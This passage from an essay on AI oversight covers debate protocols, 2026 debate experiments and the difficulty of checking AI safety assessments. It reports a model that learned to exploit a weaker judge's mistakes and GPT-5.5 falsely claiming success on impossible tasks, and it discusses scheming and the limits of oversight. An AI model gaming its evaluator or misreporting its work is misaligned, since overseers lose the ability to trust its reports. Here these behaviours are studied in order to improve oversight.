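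Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average payoff with computing power comparable to hers. How comparable depends on the number of subclaims in a split, because the bound on Bob's work contains a factor of 8 for each one. These factors multiply to 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

An honest Alice also needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the argument concludes that most studies find this. A sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, and ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If an argument has 500 subclaims and all of them have to be right, ρ is 500.

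The protocol takes much less work than checking the full argument only if ρ is well below the number of subclaims in each split. In an ordinary proof, ρ equals the number of subclaims because every part has to be right. So prover–estimator debate seems better suited to weighing many pieces of evidence than to checking proofs.

The protocol partly solves the obfuscated-arguments problem. It prevents Alice from winning with a false argument whose flaw nobody can find, but it also rejects correct arguments that are unstable, because it can't distinguish the two. This tradeoff is reasonable for an overseer who worries more about false acceptances than false rejections.

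The research also shows how hard checking can be. An early version of the 2025 paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. Other researchers are working on different protocols. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats prover–estimator debate as progress on the problem and proposes a new protocol, while *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single prover and no opponent.

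### What recent experiments found

Debate experiments have had mixed results, but some from 2026 help explain when a critic is useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In one condition, the stronger model defended its own answer. In another, a second copy of the stronger model also acted as a critic and could agree or disagree.

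Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings, where it lowered the judges' false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed their false rejection rate. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. On code, for example, a critic could offer an input that made the program fail. In one of the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge checked the answer for itself in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, when it mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead. These conditions plausibly explain the results, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

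Even if the false acceptance rate falls by ten points, an overseer can still accept many wrong claims. If 10% of claims are valid, the overseer accepts all of those, and the false acceptance rate falls from 20% to 10%, the share of accepted claims that are right rises from 36% to 53%.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it for convincing a weaker judge that its solutions were correct. The model's accuracy soon began to fall while its rewards kept rising, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. When they also trained the same model to criticise solutions, rewarding it for convincing the judge that the solutions were wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

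Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, since an overseer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which impressed the judge whether or not they were right. Limiting each critique to 150 words solved this, but it left critics less room to explain. The judge decided only whether the final answer was correct, so the experiment doesn't show that debate catches bad reasoning behind a right answer.

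Debate can also help human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of an AI model and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI system argued for one answer.

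A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so 57.6% is far from reliable. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop may have been due to chance. Using a panel of AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy, even when the panel was larger.

Participants in the study by Carro and colleagues had to weigh competing factual claims, while judges in the study by Elasky and colleagues could work through a proposed input themselves. This difference may matter a great deal, but we can't tell how much because the studies also used different judges, debaters and measures.

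### From a crash to "this system is safe"

Anyone can confirm that an input crashes a program by running the program on that input, and debate can sometimes reduce a less obvious bug to an equally simple question. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says a function gives the wrong result on a certain input. The first system traces the calculation, the reviewer disputes a call to an outside library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version of the library. A person can check which version is in use without understanding the rest of the change.

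Some bugs are harder to demonstrate. Leike acknowledged that the test that exposes a bug may be complicated, and then the overseer needs help to check the test.

"This program is safe" is a claim about every input, and failing to find a bad input may be only weak evidence for it. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a program has a serious bug. If a search would find such a bug only 10% of the time, as with the weak models in REFUTE, finding nothing only lowers the chance to 47%. If the search would find the bug 99% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 1%.

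An overseer therefore needs to know how good the search is. Leike suggested measuring this by planting flaws in some real answers and seeing how often evaluators find them with and without AI help. The result may be too optimistic if planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. An attacker could also make a program fail on just one of the 2⁶⁴ possible 64-bit inputs, then trigger the failure at will. A billion random tests would have about a one in 18 billion chance of finding it.

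Proof assistants can help with narrow claims, such as that a program never reads outside its own memory. Proving that an AI system is safe is harder, because there is no agreed formal statement to prove. But researchers can sometimes design tests that make bad behaviour easy to confirm. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites tests with impossible programming tasks, on which any report of success must be false. GPT-5.5 said it had completed such a task in 29% of cases. Each false report refutes the claim that the model never lies about its work, but passing every test wouldn't show that a model is always honest.

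Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI systems do more and more of the research needed to make their successors safe. That research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear test of success. The assessment depends on fuzzy tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding what an honesty test on the current model implies about the next one.

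Combining the evidence is hard too, even if every study is sound. Suppose ten studies each support the conclusion that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances were independent, the chance that all ten are misleading would be about one in ten million. If the studies all rely on the same doubtful assumption, it could be one in five. No single counterexample would expose the mistake of assuming independence, because the assessment is a probability and every study might report its own results correctly.

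Bowkis and colleagues expect such mistakes to be harder to find in AI research than in human research, even if the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's subject to the model. Copies of one model are likely to miss the same mistakes.

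They doubt that debate solves this. A debate might reduce the assessment to a question like "how relevant is this experiment to the next system?", but experts could still disagree about the answer. Existing protocols also have no satisfactory way to combine answers whose uncertainties are related.

Leike was more optimistic in 2023, arguing that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. The disagreement depends largely on whether people would recognise a flaw in safety research once someone pointed it out. Better critics could help a lot if people would, but if they often wouldn't, Wentworth's objection that checking can be as hard as finding is much stronger here than in mathematics. In most fields, later experiments would eventually expose the error, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a developer who wrongly trusts a safety assessment may release a dangerous system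 before anyone finds the mistake.

### Would overseers get only what they can check?

If overseers reward results that are easy to check, AI systems and the people who use them will look for those results. A model that can settle ten small finite questions in the time it takes to develop one theory would get more reward by ignoring the theory.

Debate could have a similar effect on individual answers. Recchia and colleagues imagine a model that must predict the most likely next word in a document. It may find the best answer using patterns it can't put into words. If another word is easier to defend, a debate could reward the model for choosing it instead. In safety research, developers might train systems on tasks with clear answers and hope that the skill carries over to fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm that it has without a way to evaluate the fuzzy tasks.

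Overseers can reduce this pressure by separating how they check a result from how much they reward it. They could set aside some expert time for work that can't be checked quickly, and reward good explanations separately, as First Proof did in its third batch. They could also have experts fully review a random sample of accepted results. If the experts review 60 and find nothing wrong, overseers can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all accepted results are wrong, provided the experts would have caught any errors.

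Claims that are hard to check can also become easier to check. Pratt's certificates made it easy to check that a number is prime, and formal proofs now let computers check much of mathematics, so an overseer can reward long theoretical work without having to trust every page.

These measures should work better in mathematics than in safety research, where more of the important questions need expert judgement and the experts are less reliable. If the experts all share a mistaken assumption about how AI systems behave, they could review 60 safety assessments and find nothing wrong with any of them.
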